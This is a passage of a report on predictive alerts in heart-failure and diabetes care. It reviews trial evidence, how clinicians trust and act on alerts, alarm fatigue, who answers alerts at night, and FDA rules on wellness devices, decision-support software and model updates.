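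But undertreatment would lead to little difference between the groups, and the intervention group had 40 more events than the observation group. The excess may be due to chance, since the confidence interval includes 1. A larger share of the intervention group had also had a heart attack before the trial (24% against 16%). Closer contact with nurses may have led to more events being noticed and recorded. The diuretic may also have caused harm, although the investigators linked only three serious adverse events to it.

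Comparing treated with untreated patients doesn't reliably show whether treatment helped, because the nurses withheld it from patients with other illnesses or recent drug changes, who were probably sicker to begin with. Suppose 100 of 1,000 alerts were followed by an event. If nurses treated 31% of all alerts but only 17% of those that came before an event, 17 of the 310 treated alerts (5%) would be followed by an event, compared with 83 of the 690 untreated ones (12%), so treatment would appear to halve the risk.

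A fairer test would use the observation group, whose implants also produced alerts. The investigators could apply the nurses' rules to those alerts to identify which would have qualified for treatment, then compare event rates after qualifying alerts in the two groups. This comparison would show whether treatment helped eligible patients.

In an accompanying editorial, Tariq Ahmad and Andrew Sauer write that "alerts are not treatment". They want future trials to test the whole path from alert to action, and to set targets in advance for response time, the share of alerts acted on within 48 to 72 hours, and the reasons for delay. These measures would have revealed the 31% early but might not have raised it, because much of the delay came from the protocol's own exclusions. For example, a nurse could respond to an alert within an hour but not treat the patient because a doctor had changed their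 drugs the week before, in which case the alert may have been redundant.

Sensible Medicine takes a harder line, arguing that the reasons for the failure "do not matter". That is right for a hospital deciding whether to buy the device for this purpose, because the strategy didn't work as tested. But anyone designing the next trial needs to know the reasons, partly because an older trial had run into nearly the same problem.

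### Earlier trials with implants

The older trial, OptiLink HF (2016), enrolled 1,002 patients whose defibrillators measured chest impedance and could send a silent alert to the doctor. In the alert group, 45.0% of patients died or were admitted for cardiovascular causes, compared with 48.1% of the control group. The difference was not significant. About 24% of the alerts never reached the doctor, and only 30% led to a medical intervention. *Integrating remote CIED monitoring into heart failure care*, a review, attributes the neutral result partly to these uneven responses and partly to impedance being a poor marker of congestion on its own.

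DOT-HF (2011) alerted patients directly, with an implant that sounded an alarm when impedance fell. Among its 335 participants, heart-failure admissions rose by 79%, while deaths were similar, at 19 with the alarm and 15 without. Patients with the alarm made 250 outpatient visits, compared with 84 in the control group, so many people acted on the alerts. Anxious patients went to clinics, and doctors who couldn't rule out decompensation sometimes admitted them to be safe.

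*Comparative Effectiveness of Complex Telemedicine Support in Prevention of Hospitalizations and Mortality* reports a smaller trial, of 176 patients at one German centre, that also found no benefit from impedance monitoring. The ratio for heart-failure admission was 1.23 in favour of the control group, but the interval, from 0.62 to 2.44, is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm.

REM-HF, published in 2017, followed 1,650 patients in England for a median of 2.8 years. Staff reviewed data from the patients' implants every week, while the control group had usual care. Death or an unplanned cardiovascular admission occurred in 42.4% of the monitored group and 40.8% of the control group (hazard ratio 1.01, confidence interval 0.87 to 1.18). The interval rules out a reduction in hazard of more than 13%. With weekly reviews, staff could first see a change up to seven days after it began,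 and the trial let local staff decide how to respond.

The main exception is IN-TIME, which tested daily automatic monitoring of implants in 664 patients. Over a year, ten patients died in the monitored group and 27 in the control group. *Evaluation of real-world application of cardiac implantable electronic device-based multi-sensor algorithm* attributes the difference to staff responding early to signs of decompensation in the daily data. But the systematic review lists IN-TIME as one of the two randomised trials that did not significantly reduce heart-failure admissions, so some of the benefit probably came from finding other problems, such as irregular rhythms or pacing faults. The number of deaths was also small.

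### Pressure sensors in the pulmonary artery

Implanted pressure sensors have the best record in heart failure. In the CHAMPION trial (2011), 550 patients with marked symptoms and a recent hospital admission received Abbott's CardioMEMS sensor. All of them took a reading each day at home, but doctors saw the readings for only about half of them. Over six months, the group whose doctors saw the readings had 84 heart-failure admissions and the other group had 120, a 28% lower rate.

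The doctors acted on the information far more than the nurses in ALLEVIATE-HF did. In six months they changed drugs 2,468 times in the monitored group, about nine times per patient, compared with 1,061 times in the control group, about four per patient. They had a target range for the pressure and could see within days whether a dose change had moved it.

The trial can't fully separate the effect of the readings from that of extra advice, because nurses employed by the sensor's maker contacted the doctors of monitored patients with suggestions about treatment. The control group's doctors did not get these suggestions.

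*Pulmonary artery pressure monitoring in chronic heart failure* describes both CHAMPION and a later trial, GUIDE-HF, as reporting significant reductions in heart-failure admissions. This overstates GUIDE-HF's result. The trial's main analysis of 1,000 patients counted deaths, admissions and urgent visits, and found 253 events in the monitored group and 289 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.16). The Covid-19 pandemic began during follow-up, and admissions fell everywhere. An analysis limited to the period before the pandemic found 19% fewer events in the monitored group (P = 0.049).

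MONITOR-HF (2023) showed a larger effect. Among 348 Dutch patients, the sensor group had 117 heart-failure admissions and the control group had 212. The monitored patients also reported a better quality of life. Everyone knew who had a sensor, because the control group didn't get one. Doctors decide on admissions and patients answer the questionnaires, so knowing this could have influenced both results.

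A pooled analysis of the three trials found a reduction of about 30% in heart-failure admissions. In August 2026 the European Society of Cardiology strengthened its advice to doctors about the sensor for patients with marked symptoms from "may consider" to "should consider", according to *Abbott Technologies Included in Updated ESC Heart Failure Guidelines* (Hodson, 2026).

### Patches and other wearable or home sensors

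No wearable has comparable evidence yet. The best-known positive result is for a patch made by ZOLL, which uses radio waves to estimate fluid in the chest and also records the ECG, breathing, activity and posture. Boehmer, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a Novel Wearable Sensor on Heart Failure Rehospitalization*, enrolled 522 patients within ten days of leaving hospital, and all of them wore the patch for up to 90 days. The study team sent one group's data to their doctors and withheld the other group's. Patients whose doctors received the data had a 38% lower risk of readmission for heart failure.

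Hiding the data was good practice, but the team did not assign patients to the groups at random, so the patients or hospitals in the two groups may have differed in ways that affect readmission. Doctors also knew which group they were in, and I.M. Matters' *Wearable sensor reduces heart failure rehospitalization, industry study finds* (2024) points out that the manufacturer ran the study.

A randomised trial of the same system was due to start in October 2026, with 800 patients in nine countries and main results expected after August 2028. According to Syfrah's copy of the registry entry, the control group gets standard care and no patch, so the alerts won't be the only difference between the groups. Patients can join only if they are taking low doses of the standard heart-failure drugs, and doctors may use the patch's data to raise those doses. The drugs reduce admissions by themselves,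 so if the patch group does better, part of the reason could be that its doctors raised the doses sooner, with the alerts adding little. The last item in the trial's win ratio is a blood marker of strain on the heart, so the result could also favour the patch even if it prevents no admissions.

LINK-HF2, the randomised follow-up to LINK-HF, has the better design. Every patient wears the chest patch, but the software sends alerts for only half of them. Doctors who get an alert follow written instructions to change drugs or arrange a visit. The trial enrolled 176 US veterans instead of the planned 240 and finished in October 2024. According to Syfrah, the investigators posted results on ClinicalTrials.gov on 28 April 2026. Syfrah's list of related publications includes a paper on the pilot phase with clinicians but none on the randomised comparison.

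A trial of this size could not settle whether the alerts reduce readmissions, whatever difference it found. Suppose each group had 88 patients and 22 in the control group (a quarter, about the rate in LINK-HF) were readmitted for heart failure. The difference would be significant only if the alert group had 11 readmissions or fewer, half the control group's number. MedPath's *Continuous Wearable Monitoring Analytics to Improve Outcomes in Heart Failure* shows that the investigators intended a feasibility study to help design a larger trial. Their other measures, such as how often the patch was working and how often clinicians responded, are more useful for that purpose.

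HF-TRACK, presented in October 2026, tested a home device that measures leg volume without any action by the patient. *Heartfelt Edema Monitor Improves HF Outcomes, May Provide Durable Benefit* (Cleland, 2026) reports on 186 patients with a history of swollen legs, of whom 95 had the device first and 91 began in the control group. There were 9 heart-failure events with the device and 19 without it, a hazard ratio of 0.47.

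The title of the conference presentation calls this reduction significant, but the P value was 0.0524, and the investigators reported a 90% confidence interval instead of the usual 95%. Counting only each patient's first event, there were 7 events in one group and 13 in the other (P = 0.12). Three more events in one group and three fewer in the other would have nearly erased the difference. The result justifies a larger trial. Cleland thinks the benefit may last about 30 days after monitoring, which would make the device look less effective in a trial where patients switch groups.

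*Treatment Guided by Noninvasive Device to Monitor Lung Congestion* (AlphaGalileo, 2026) describes a trial at Hillel Yaffe Medical Center in Israel of 150 patients who had heart failure with normal pumping. Patients whose doctors used lung impedance to guide treatment at monthly visits had 19 admissions, compared with 93 in the control group. This 80% reduction is far larger than any other trial in this section found, and it comes from one hospital, so it needs repeating elsewhere before anyone relies on it. Unlike with an alert system, the doctor gets the measurement while the patient is in the room and can change the dose immediately, which may matter.

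No randomised trial of HeartLogic has reported results yet. Sauer, Stolen and colleagues (2025), in *Results of the Precision Event Monitoring for Patients With Heart Failure*, followed 2,155 patients in PREEMPT-HF and hid the index from patients and clinicians. The alerts came before 78.3% of heart-failure admissions and outpatient visits, with 1.18 false alerts per patient-year. That false-alert rate is close to the one in MultiSENSE, which was also blinded, and supports the view that unblinded studies found lower rates because of how clinicians classified the alerts. But nobody acted on an alert in PREEMPT-HF, so the study can't show whether acting helps. A Danish trial is now randomising patients to HeartLogic-guided or usual care, according to TrialX's *Danish Pragmatic Randomized Trial to Evaluate the Effect of HeartLogic-Guided Management*.

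### Pumps that pause insulin

In diabetes, the response to a prediction can be automatic, so nobody has to wake up, answer a phone or make a decision. A pump with predictive low-glucose suspend uses sensor readings to forecast glucose about half an hour ahead, and stops delivering insulin if the forecast is too low. It resumes delivery when glucose recovers.

Maahs, Calhoun and colleagues tested an early version in *A Randomized Trial of a Home System to Reduce Nocturnal Hypoglycemia in Type 1 Diabetes* (2014). They randomised nights instead of people, so each of the 45 participants had some nights with the system on and some with it off, without knowing which. Glucose fell to 60 mg/dL or below on 196 of 942 nights with the system on (21%) and 322 of 970 with it off (33%). Morning glucose was about 11 mg/dL higher after nights with the system on.

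This small trial recorded 518 nights with low blood glucose, more than twice the number of events in ALLEVIATE-HF, which had 16 times as many participants. Comparing each participant with themselves also removes the differences between patients that complicate heart-failure studies.

In the PROLOG trial, Forlenza, Li and colleagues (2018) tested a commercial pump with a function that pauses insulin if glucose is predicted to fall below 80 mg/dL within 30 minutes. The 103 participants, aged 6 to 72, each spent three weeks with the function and three weeks without it, in random order. Median time below 70 mg/dL was 2.6% with it and 3.2% without it. The estimated difference was 0.8 percentage points (P < 0.001), or about 12 minutes a day. Average glucose did not rise.

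The pump was paused for an average of 104 minutes a day to prevent those 12 minutes of low glucose. Many of the pauses were probably unnecessary, which would be wasteful by the standards of a heart-failure clinic, but an unnecessary pause of a few minutes does little harm, and the pump corrects it when the next readings come in. The forecast is a straight line fitted to the last four sensor readings. A neural network could easily make better predictions, but this simple forecast, combined with an immediate response, was enough to reduce lows.

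### Roche's night warnings in everyday use

Users of Roche's Night Low Predict have to read the forecast and correctly decide on a snack or a smaller dose themselves. In the retrospective analysis of 249 adults that The Medical Republic reported, the users also chose which nights to use the feature.

That choice can bias the comparison between nights with and without the feature in either direction. If the feature has no effect, but people remember to check it on calm evenings, when the risk of a low is 8%, and forget it on chaotic ones, when the risk is 16%, it will seem to halve the risk. Now suppose it prevents a quarter of lows, but people check it mainly after sport or a few drinks, when the risk would otherwise be 20%, and skip it on ordinary nights, when the risk is 10%. It will then look harmful, because people will have lows on 15% of nights with the feature and 10% without it.

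Comparing each person with themselves removes fixed differences between people, but not differences from one evening to the next. Statisticians can adjust for bedtime glucose and recent insulin, which the app records, but not for exercise or alcohol that nobody logged. People who keep using an app are also likely to be those who find it helpful, so the results may not apply to people who stopped using it.

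Roche could answer the question by copying the design of the 2014 pump trial. The app would calculate its forecast every night and, with the users' consent, show it on a random half of nights. In Roche's tests, lows occurred on about 14% of nights. At that rate, 249 people would have about 1,000 nights with a low in a month, enough to detect a reduction of about a sixth. For safety, the forecast would have to stay visible on nights with very high risk, so the results would apply only to the other nights.

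### What the successful responses have in common

| Trial | Signal | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOT-HF | Chest impedance | The patient hears an alarm and contacts the clinic | 79% more heart-failure admissions |
| OptiLink HF | Chest impedance | The doctor gets an alert, and 30% of alerts lead to treatment | No significant difference |
| REM-HF | Several implant signals | Staff review the data every week | No difference |
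| ALLEVIATE-HF | Risk status from a loop recorder | Nurses arrange four days of extra diuretic, for 31% of first alerts within 14 days | No benefit |
| CHAMPION | Pulmonary artery pressure | Doctors adjust drugs to bring the pressure into a target range | 28% fewer heart-failure admissions |
| PROLOG | Forecast of low glucose | The pump pauses insulin | About 12 fewer minutes a day below 70 mg/dL |

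The accuracy of the prediction doesn't explain this pattern. CHAMPION's doctors had no forecasting model, and PROLOG's pump had a very simple one.

In both successful trials, the signal measured something the treatment directly changes. Insulin lowers glucose, and a diuretic lowers pressure in the pulmonary artery. A composite risk score can rise because of an infection or an irregular heart rhythm, which extra diuretic won't treat. In ALLEVIATE-HF, 76% of patients had atrial fibrillation or a related rhythm disorder.

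Treatment can also be corrected more easily when the signal is closely related to the problem being treated. An insulin pump that has paused restarts when glucose rises, and a doctor who sees that the pressure is still high can raise the dose again. ALLEVIATE-HF used a fixed four-day course, so the dose didn't depend on how the patient responded.

How quickly a clinic or device must respond to an alert depends on the lead time. A pump that responds within five minutes to a 30-minute forecast still has most of the warning time left, but a nurse who responds after 14 days to a signal that comes a week before admission is too late. The same nurse might be in time with HeartLogic, whose median lead time is 34 days. Before a trial, a team can check whether its clinic responds fast enough by comparing the clinic's delay with the lead time in past data.

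The remaining difficulty is that monitoring brings patients more attention, which may help by itself. TIM-HF2, a German trial of home scales, blood-pressure cuffs and ECG devices in 1,571 patients, reduced the share of days lost to death or unplanned cardiovascular admission from 6.6% to 4.9%. Its patients also had a telemedical centre staffed day and night by heart-failure doctors and nurses, as *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure* explains. The same model had not reduced deaths in an earlier trial, TIM-HF, which the investigators used to identify the patients most likely to benefit.

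Regular phone calls can help even without a sensor. *Remote Patient Monitoring in Heart Failure* cites a 2015 Cochrane review in which structured telephone support reduced deaths compared with usual care. To measure what the alerts add, a trial would have to give the control group as many calls as the alert group, made at times unrelated to the control group's hidden alerts.

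## Whether clinicians and patients trust and use the alerts

People trust a model appropriately if they rely on it when it is right and override it when it is wrong. They can trust it too much or too little, and the share of alerts they act on doesn't show which. Suppose 25 of 100 alerts are real and a nurse acts on 25. The nurse may have picked exactly the real ones, or may have chosen at random and acted on about 6 real alerts and 19 false ones. Measuring trust therefore requires both the share of real alerts that staff act on and the share of false alerts they dismiss, which means checking afterwards which alerts were real.

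### Alerts that doctors didn't follow up

In OptiLink HF, the trial in which only 30% of chest-impedance alerts led to treatment, the protocol told doctors to review the implant's data and phone the patient after each alert. In *Remote Monitoring With Appropriate Reaction to Alerts Was Associated With Improved Outcomes*, Wintrich, Pavlicek and colleagues (2021) assessed the responses to the 1,365 alerts that arrived. They called a response appropriate if the doctor phoned within two working days, made the later contacts that the protocol required, and started treatment for decompensation. The last condition presumably applied only to patients who were decompensating, since otherwise at most 30% of responses could have been appropriate. Doctors responded appropriately to 758 alerts (55.5%). Including the quarter of alerts that never arrived, about 42% got an appropriate response.

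Patients whose doctors responded appropriately to every alert had a lower risk of cardiovascular death or heart-failure admission than patients in usual care (hazard ratio 0.61, confidence interval 0.39 to 0.95). This doesn't prove that the responses lowered the risk, because the trial did not assign them at random. Only 113 of the 356 patients with alerts got an appropriate response every time, and patients with fewer alerts were more likely to be in that group. If each alert has a 55.5% chance of an appropriate response, a patient with one alert has a 55.5% chance of being in the group, and a patient with four has a 9% chance. The group would then contain mostly patients with few alerts, who were probably less ill to begin with.

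Doctors also have a reason to ignore this kind of alert. *Impact of Remote Monitoring on Hospitalizations for Heart Failure* covers five years at one US centre, where staff checked the same fluid index monthly in 279 patients. A month after the 459 abnormal readings with follow-up, 48% of the patients had seen their cardiologist and 20% had a change in medication. Only 10 of the 459 readings came within 30 days of a heart-failure admission, and in four of those the patient was already in hospital when staff first phoned. Some of the medication changes may have prevented admissions, but a doctor who sees this pattern for a few years will still learn that an abnormal reading can usually wait.

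### Three explanations for the HeartLogic figure

HeartLogic has a better record than impedance alone, but many of its alerts also lead to no treatment. Guerra, D'Onofrio and colleagues (2022), in *Decongestive treatment adjustments in heart failure patients remotely monitored*, followed 229 patients at eight Italian centres, where doctors could respond to alerts as they saw fit. Of 242 alerts, 137 led to action on heart failure and 105 (43%) did not. Others quote the second share as 44% because the paper gives the first as 56%.

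According to the paper, the clinicians judged those 105 alerts to be unexplained, impossible to act on or due to another condition. A reader, Dr Imamura, took this to mean that 44% of alerts had nothing to do with heart failure. In reply, Guerra, Stronati and colleagues (2022) describe the figure as the share of alerts that physicians did not follow up. They say that these alerts could have been false, that clinicians could already have been treating the problem, or that the alerts could have been real and neglected. They suspect that neglect is common, because many doctors still wait for symptoms. Two of the reply's four writers work for Boston Scientific, which sells HeartLogic and has an interest in that explanation.

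In the earlier Italian study of 100 HeartLogic alerts, 40 did not reflect worsening heart failure, 12 concerned a known problem and 5 concerned a new problem that clinicians did not act on. If the 105 alerts divide in roughly the same way, about 74 were false, 22 concerned known problems and 9 concerned new problems that were neglected. But in both studies the clinicians classified their own alerts. A doctor who phones, hears of no symptoms and records the alert as unexplained may have missed early congestion, and that would not count as neglect in either study.

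The patients' later outcomes would be better evidence. The median alert in the eight-centre study lasted 42 days, so 105 alerts cover about 12 patient-years. At the event rates in MultiSENSE (0.80 per patient-year during alerts and 0.08 outside them), about ten heart-failure events should have followed if the alerts were as serious as those in MultiSENSE, and about one if they were all false. The centres recorded clinical events, so they could make this comparison.

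Even when doctors treated, they were often late. In 56 cases the only response was more diuretic, and in 26 of these it came more than two weeks after the alert, with an average delay of 40 days. Alerts lasted a median of 62 days with late treatment and 28 days with early treatment. Much of that difference follows from how the groups are defined, because an alert has to last more than two weeks to be treated late. Subtracting the average delay (40 days for late treatment, 5 for early) leaves about three weeks in both groups, which suggests that the diuretic worked about as fast whenever it was given.

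The late group did need more hospital or intravenous treatment afterwards (8 of 26 patients, against 1 of 30). Part of that difference may arise because alerts that last longer are more likely to be true. *Performance of a HeartLogicTM Based Care Path* found that true alerts lasted longer and reached a higher index than false ones. Waiting a few weeks therefore helps a doctor tell them apart, but it also uses up the lead time that makes the alert useful. A phone call in the first week, and another if the index keeps rising, would avoid most of this trade-off.

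### The pilot phase of LINK-HF2

Before the randomised phase of LINK-HF2, the investigators piloted the chest-patch alerts at two veterans' hospitals. They tracked responses to the alerts and interviewed 13 clinicians and 12 of the 27 patients (Sideris, Weir and Schmalfuss, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Analytics in Heart Failure*).

Clinicians responded within 24 hours 95% of the time, far faster than the doctors in OptiLink HF, and 26.7% of the responses led to clinical action. Clinicians may respond more slowly outside a study, when researchers aren't recording their response times. Nobody knows whether they acted on the right alerts.

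In the interviews, even a quick response could be a burden, because dealing with one notification meant reading the patient's record, reaching the patient and often consulting a colleague. How much clinicians trusted the alerts, and how much advice they wanted with them, depended on their role. A clinician who can change a dose alone needs different information from one who has to persuade a doctor to do it. Experience with other home-monitoring programmes also affected how clinics used the alerts.

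The clinicians also expected the system to let them do less monitoring themselves. This could lead them to assume wrongly that a patient without an alert is stable. LINK-HF's alerts missed at least one in ten admissions, and perhaps three in ten, and a clinic that stops checking on patients without alerts will not see those admissions coming.

After the pilot, the team merged repeated alerts within 72 hours into one, expanded the training for clinicians, and taught patients more about what a notification means (Stehlik, 2023, *LINK-HF Continuous Wearable Monitoring Analytics to Detect Heart Failure Exacerbation*). Merging saves work, but it can also raise the percentage of alerts acted on without any change in behavior. If three alerts in two days lead to one change of dose, the clinic has acted on 33% of its alerts when they are counted separately and 100% when they are merged.

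At other clinics, alerts have taken a lot of staff time. *Evaluation of real-world application of cardiac implantable electronic device-based multi-sensor algorithm* puts the staff time for HeartLogic at about 1,131 hours a year per 1,000 patients, or 0.57 of a full-time post. At roughly one alert per patient-year, that is more than an hour per alert, including the weekly reminders, compared with the twenty minutes allowed in an earlier section's threshold example. *Application of Telemedicine in the Management of Cardiovascular Diseases* reports that staff often have to watch several manufacturers' websites at once, and that linking one of them to the hospital's records can take months. The cardiologist Biykem Bozkurt, whose hospital took part in LINK-HF2, told MDedge News that a different wearable monitor, which had just done well in a study, required "a lot of clinical time and effort".

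### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. Its first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence in it, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

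| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The AI was fictitious and the researchers chose its error rate, so the figures show how people respond to advice they believe comes from a good system, not how often real software would mislead a radiologist.

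*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, cites a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice raised the chance of a correct decision tenfold (presumably the odds, since a 50% chance can't rise tenfold), while wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were without AI. Juniors, non-specialists and people who had difficulty checking the advice were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

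The review reports that system explanations, which are meant to help clinicians spot bad reasoning, do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. One likely reason is that a fluent explanation makes a wrong answer more persuasive without making it easier to check.

These experiments concern diagnosis, as does more recent work. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compares explanation formats in radiology, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tests whether physicians rely too much on a voice assistant. The results may not carry over to sensor alerts, because the error rates are so different. The fictitious mammogram system was wrong in 30% of the later cases, whereas a heart-failure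 alert with a low PPV can be wrong nine times in ten. Nurses who make ten fruitless calls in a row are more likely to stop believing the alert. Overreliance is a greater danger with glucose sensors, because they are usually right. It is also easier to avoid, because patients can check a glucose reading with a finger-prick in a minute but have no way to check a HeartLogic index at home.

In *Simulated case management of home telemonitoring*, Cuba Gyllensten, Crundall-Goode and colleagues (2017) built a simulated monitoring station from the data of 91 heart-failure patients and gave experienced clinicians virtual caseloads. They compared simple weight rules with trend and impedance algorithms, looking at the clinicians' decisions and the time they spent on alerts. They did not compare alerts with and without explanations. The same set-up could test this by showing some clinicians only the alert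 and others also the signals that caused it, with some alerts deliberately wrong.

Such a test would suit HeartLogic, because doctors can already look at the separate signals behind the index. Guerra, Stronati and colleagues suggest that an alert driven by changes in the heart sounds calls for more diuretic, and one driven by atrial fibrillation and a fast night heart rate calls for treating the rhythm. Doctors can check this kind of explanation, for example with an ECG, but it has yet to be shown whether it improves their decisions.

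### When the alarm goes to the patient

In DOT-HF, a trial of an implant that sounded an alarm, both patients and doctors relied too much on the alerts. The investigators stopped the trial early because heart-failure admissions rose. McBeath and colleagues partly blame the sound, because patients, families and emergency doctors find an alarm coming from someone's chest hard to ignore. Any of them could have overridden the alarm, but none had a good way to show that it was wrong.

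With glucose sensors, the more familiar problem is alarm fatigue, in which people who hear too many alarms respond slowly, ignore them or switch them off. The number of alarms rises steeply with the share that are false. Someone on insulin typically has about five lows a week. If a quarter of alerts are false, warning of all five lows takes about seven alerts a week. If 85% are false, as when Dave and colleagues tried to predict every brief low, it takes about 34 alerts a week, or about five a day, some of them at night.

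Accuracy studies usually score alerts as if somebody always hears them, so they leave out the events missed while alerts are switched off. The bedtime model by Mosquera-Lopez and Jacobs caught 94% of lows, and Roche's app caught 55%. Someone who turned off the bedtime model on more than 41% of nights out of annoyance would catch fewer lows with it than with Roche's app left on every night. The nights when people turn off an alarm may also be the riskiest, for instance after an evening of drinking, when they want to sleep.

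People who stop using the sensor disappear from the data, which makes an app look more acceptable than it is. Developers should therefore report each alert's sensitivity along with how many users still have it switched on after three and six months. Personal thresholds and pumps that pause insulin automatically should both help by reducing the number of alarms a person hears.

### Who answers an alert at night

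No clinic can respond to a glucose alert in time. When low glucose is 20 minutes away, the wearer, someone in the same home or the pump has to respond. A person who lives alone and sleeps through alarms is helped much more by a pump that responds automatically, or by eating a bedtime snack more readily, than by a better forecast.

Heart failure allows more time, so a clinic can take responsibility for responding to alerts, but its deadline has to fit their lead time. Under OptiLink HF's standard of two working days, an alert on Friday evening could wait about four days, until late on Tuesday. That would still leave weeks to act with HeartLogic's typical lead time, but only two or three days with LINK-HF's.

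Some programmes set a stricter target and make named staff responsible for alerts. *The Novel Data Collection and Analytics Tools for Remote Patient Monitoring*, a trial protocol, requires a monitoring nurse to deal with every alert within 24 hours and pass it to the clinical team if necessary. That is reasonable for one of its triggers, a weight gain of more than 3 pounds (1.4 kg) in a day, but too long for another, a systolic blood pressure below 80 mmHg, which can mean the patient is about to collapse. A clinic needs a separate deadline for each kind of alert, and a programme that reads alerts only in office hours shouldn't collect signals that need a response within the hour.

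*Structuring telemonitoring in heart failure care in The Netherlands* describes a programme that sends alerts to nurses at a central service, who can text the patient through the app or phone them using a prepared script. Patients can also phone the nurses. TIM-HF2 went further and staffed its centre day and night. At the veterans' hospital in West Palm Beach, pharmacists answer HeartLogic alerts and adjust the drugs, according to *Heart failure diagnostic alerts prompt pharmacist evaluation and medication optimization*. That article also reports that 80% of alerts gave clinicians new information. The figure matches the 48 of 60 meaningful alerts in the first Italian study. If that is its source, only 48% of all alerts gave new information, and staff who expect 80% will quickly lose trust in the system.

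Legal responsibility for an unread alert varies between countries and depends on what the clinic promised, but the practical gaps are easier to identify. A named nurse needs a named deputy for weekends and holidays. Somebody also has to check for devices that have stopped transmitting, because the clinic would otherwise not notice the missing alerts. In their editorial on ALLEVIATE-HF, where nurses treated few first alerts within two weeks, Ahmad and Sauer ask future trials to report how long staff take to acknowledge an alert, how often they override it and whether they complete each step of escalation (ACC). A clinic that recorded the same information could tell whether an alert went unanswered because nobody saw it or because somebody decided not to act.

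Patients need a written notice of the alert system's limits before they start wearing the sensor. The notice should give the hours when staff read alerts and the longest time a patient might wait for a call. It should say plainly that hearing nothing from the clinic doesn't mean all is well, and list the symptoms, such as breathlessness at rest, for which the patient should call an ambulance whatever the device shows.

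## Approval, monitoring and updating after release

A company that sells a warning model has to satisfy a regulator before release and keep checking the model afterwards. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its guidance documents describe how it interprets the law but aren't binding, so a company can meet the law's requirements in another way.

### Wellness feature or medical device

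US law counts a product as a medical device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Whether a wristband is a medical device can therefore depend on what its maker claims it does.

Under the FDA's *General Wellness* policy (2026), which replaced a 2019 version on 6 January, a wearable can estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or glucose without FDA review if it doesn't pierce the skin, makes no disease claims and doesn't prompt a specific clinical action. Readings that look like clinical values need validation, but the maker's own tests can provide it. The wearable can suggest seeing a health professional, provided the message names no disease, doesn't call the reading abnormal and isn't part of ongoing monitoring of an illness. The policy doesn't cover CGMs or any product with alerts for managing a disease.

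Covington's *FDA issues revised guidance on general wellness products* (2026), a law firm's commentary, expects some ambiguities in the guidance to make it hard to apply. One likely case is a watch that shows resting heart rate against a personal baseline. The policy allows trends and baselines, but the same chart becomes a medical product if the maker says it helps people with heart failure spot fluid build-up. The policy doesn't establish that a wellness product works, so anyone who feeds its readings into a warning model should test them first.

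Some software for clinicians also escapes review. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), it has to meet four conditions. It must not analyse images or patterns of sensor signals, it must work from medical information, it must support a clinician's decision without dictating it, and it must let the clinician check the reasoning. The agency's examples include several close relatives of the models in this field:

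| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Gives a clinician follow-up options based on a lung patient's age and average daily steps | Not a device |
| Estimates future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules |
| Makes the same estimate for the next 24 hours | Device |
| Predicts heart-failure admission from daily wearable readings | Device |
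| Checks CGM readings every 30 minutes for possible lows and notifies the clinician | Device |
| Gives recommendations to patients or caregivers | Device |

Shortening the prediction horizon is enough to make a risk estimate a regulated device, because a clinician has no time to check the reasoning behind an urgent warning.

The guidance changed twice in January 2026. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the first revision, on 6 January, removed a discussion of automation bias and time-critical decisions, and argues that this frees more software from review. The change is small for sensor alerts because software that analyses repeated CGM readings still fails the first condition, and urgency still counts against software under the fourth. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual for the agency to make changes of this size without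 asking for public comment. A correction on 29 January removed leftover wording.

### The evidence behind clearance

A device reaches the US market by one of three main routes. In a 510(k), the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. De Novo is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval, for the riskiest devices, requires the company to show directly that the device is safe and effective.

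US regulations set accuracy limits for CGMs that work with other devices such as insulin pumps. The company has to show with 95% confidence that more than 85% of readings below 70 mg/dL are within 15 mg/dL of a blood measurement. Over the whole range, more than 87% of readings have to be within 20%. These limits apply to current readings, so a sensor can meet them even if forecasts based on its data are poor.

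The evidence behind heart failure monitors has varied with what their makers claimed. HeartLogic reached the US market in 2017 mainly on the evidence of MultiSENSE, a blinded study of its accuracy. CardioMEMS had a randomised trial, but in 2011 FDA advisers questioned whether the benefit came from the pressure readings or from the nurses who advised the doctors. The FDA did not approve it until 2014, after reviewing more data. A clinic that buys a cleared product therefore needs to find out whether the company showed that the alerts are accurate or that acting on them helps.

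The FDA's broader guidance on AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is still a draft, dated January 2025. It covers what to submit and how to manage a model throughout its life, and includes an example model card, a short summary of a model for its users. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

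### Changing a model after clearance

A maker normally needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan reduces this work because the company describes its intended changes in advance and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, final since August 2025, recommends that the plan include the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their effects. Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains that the company has to make a new submission if a change isn't in the plan or can't meet the plan's acceptance criteria.

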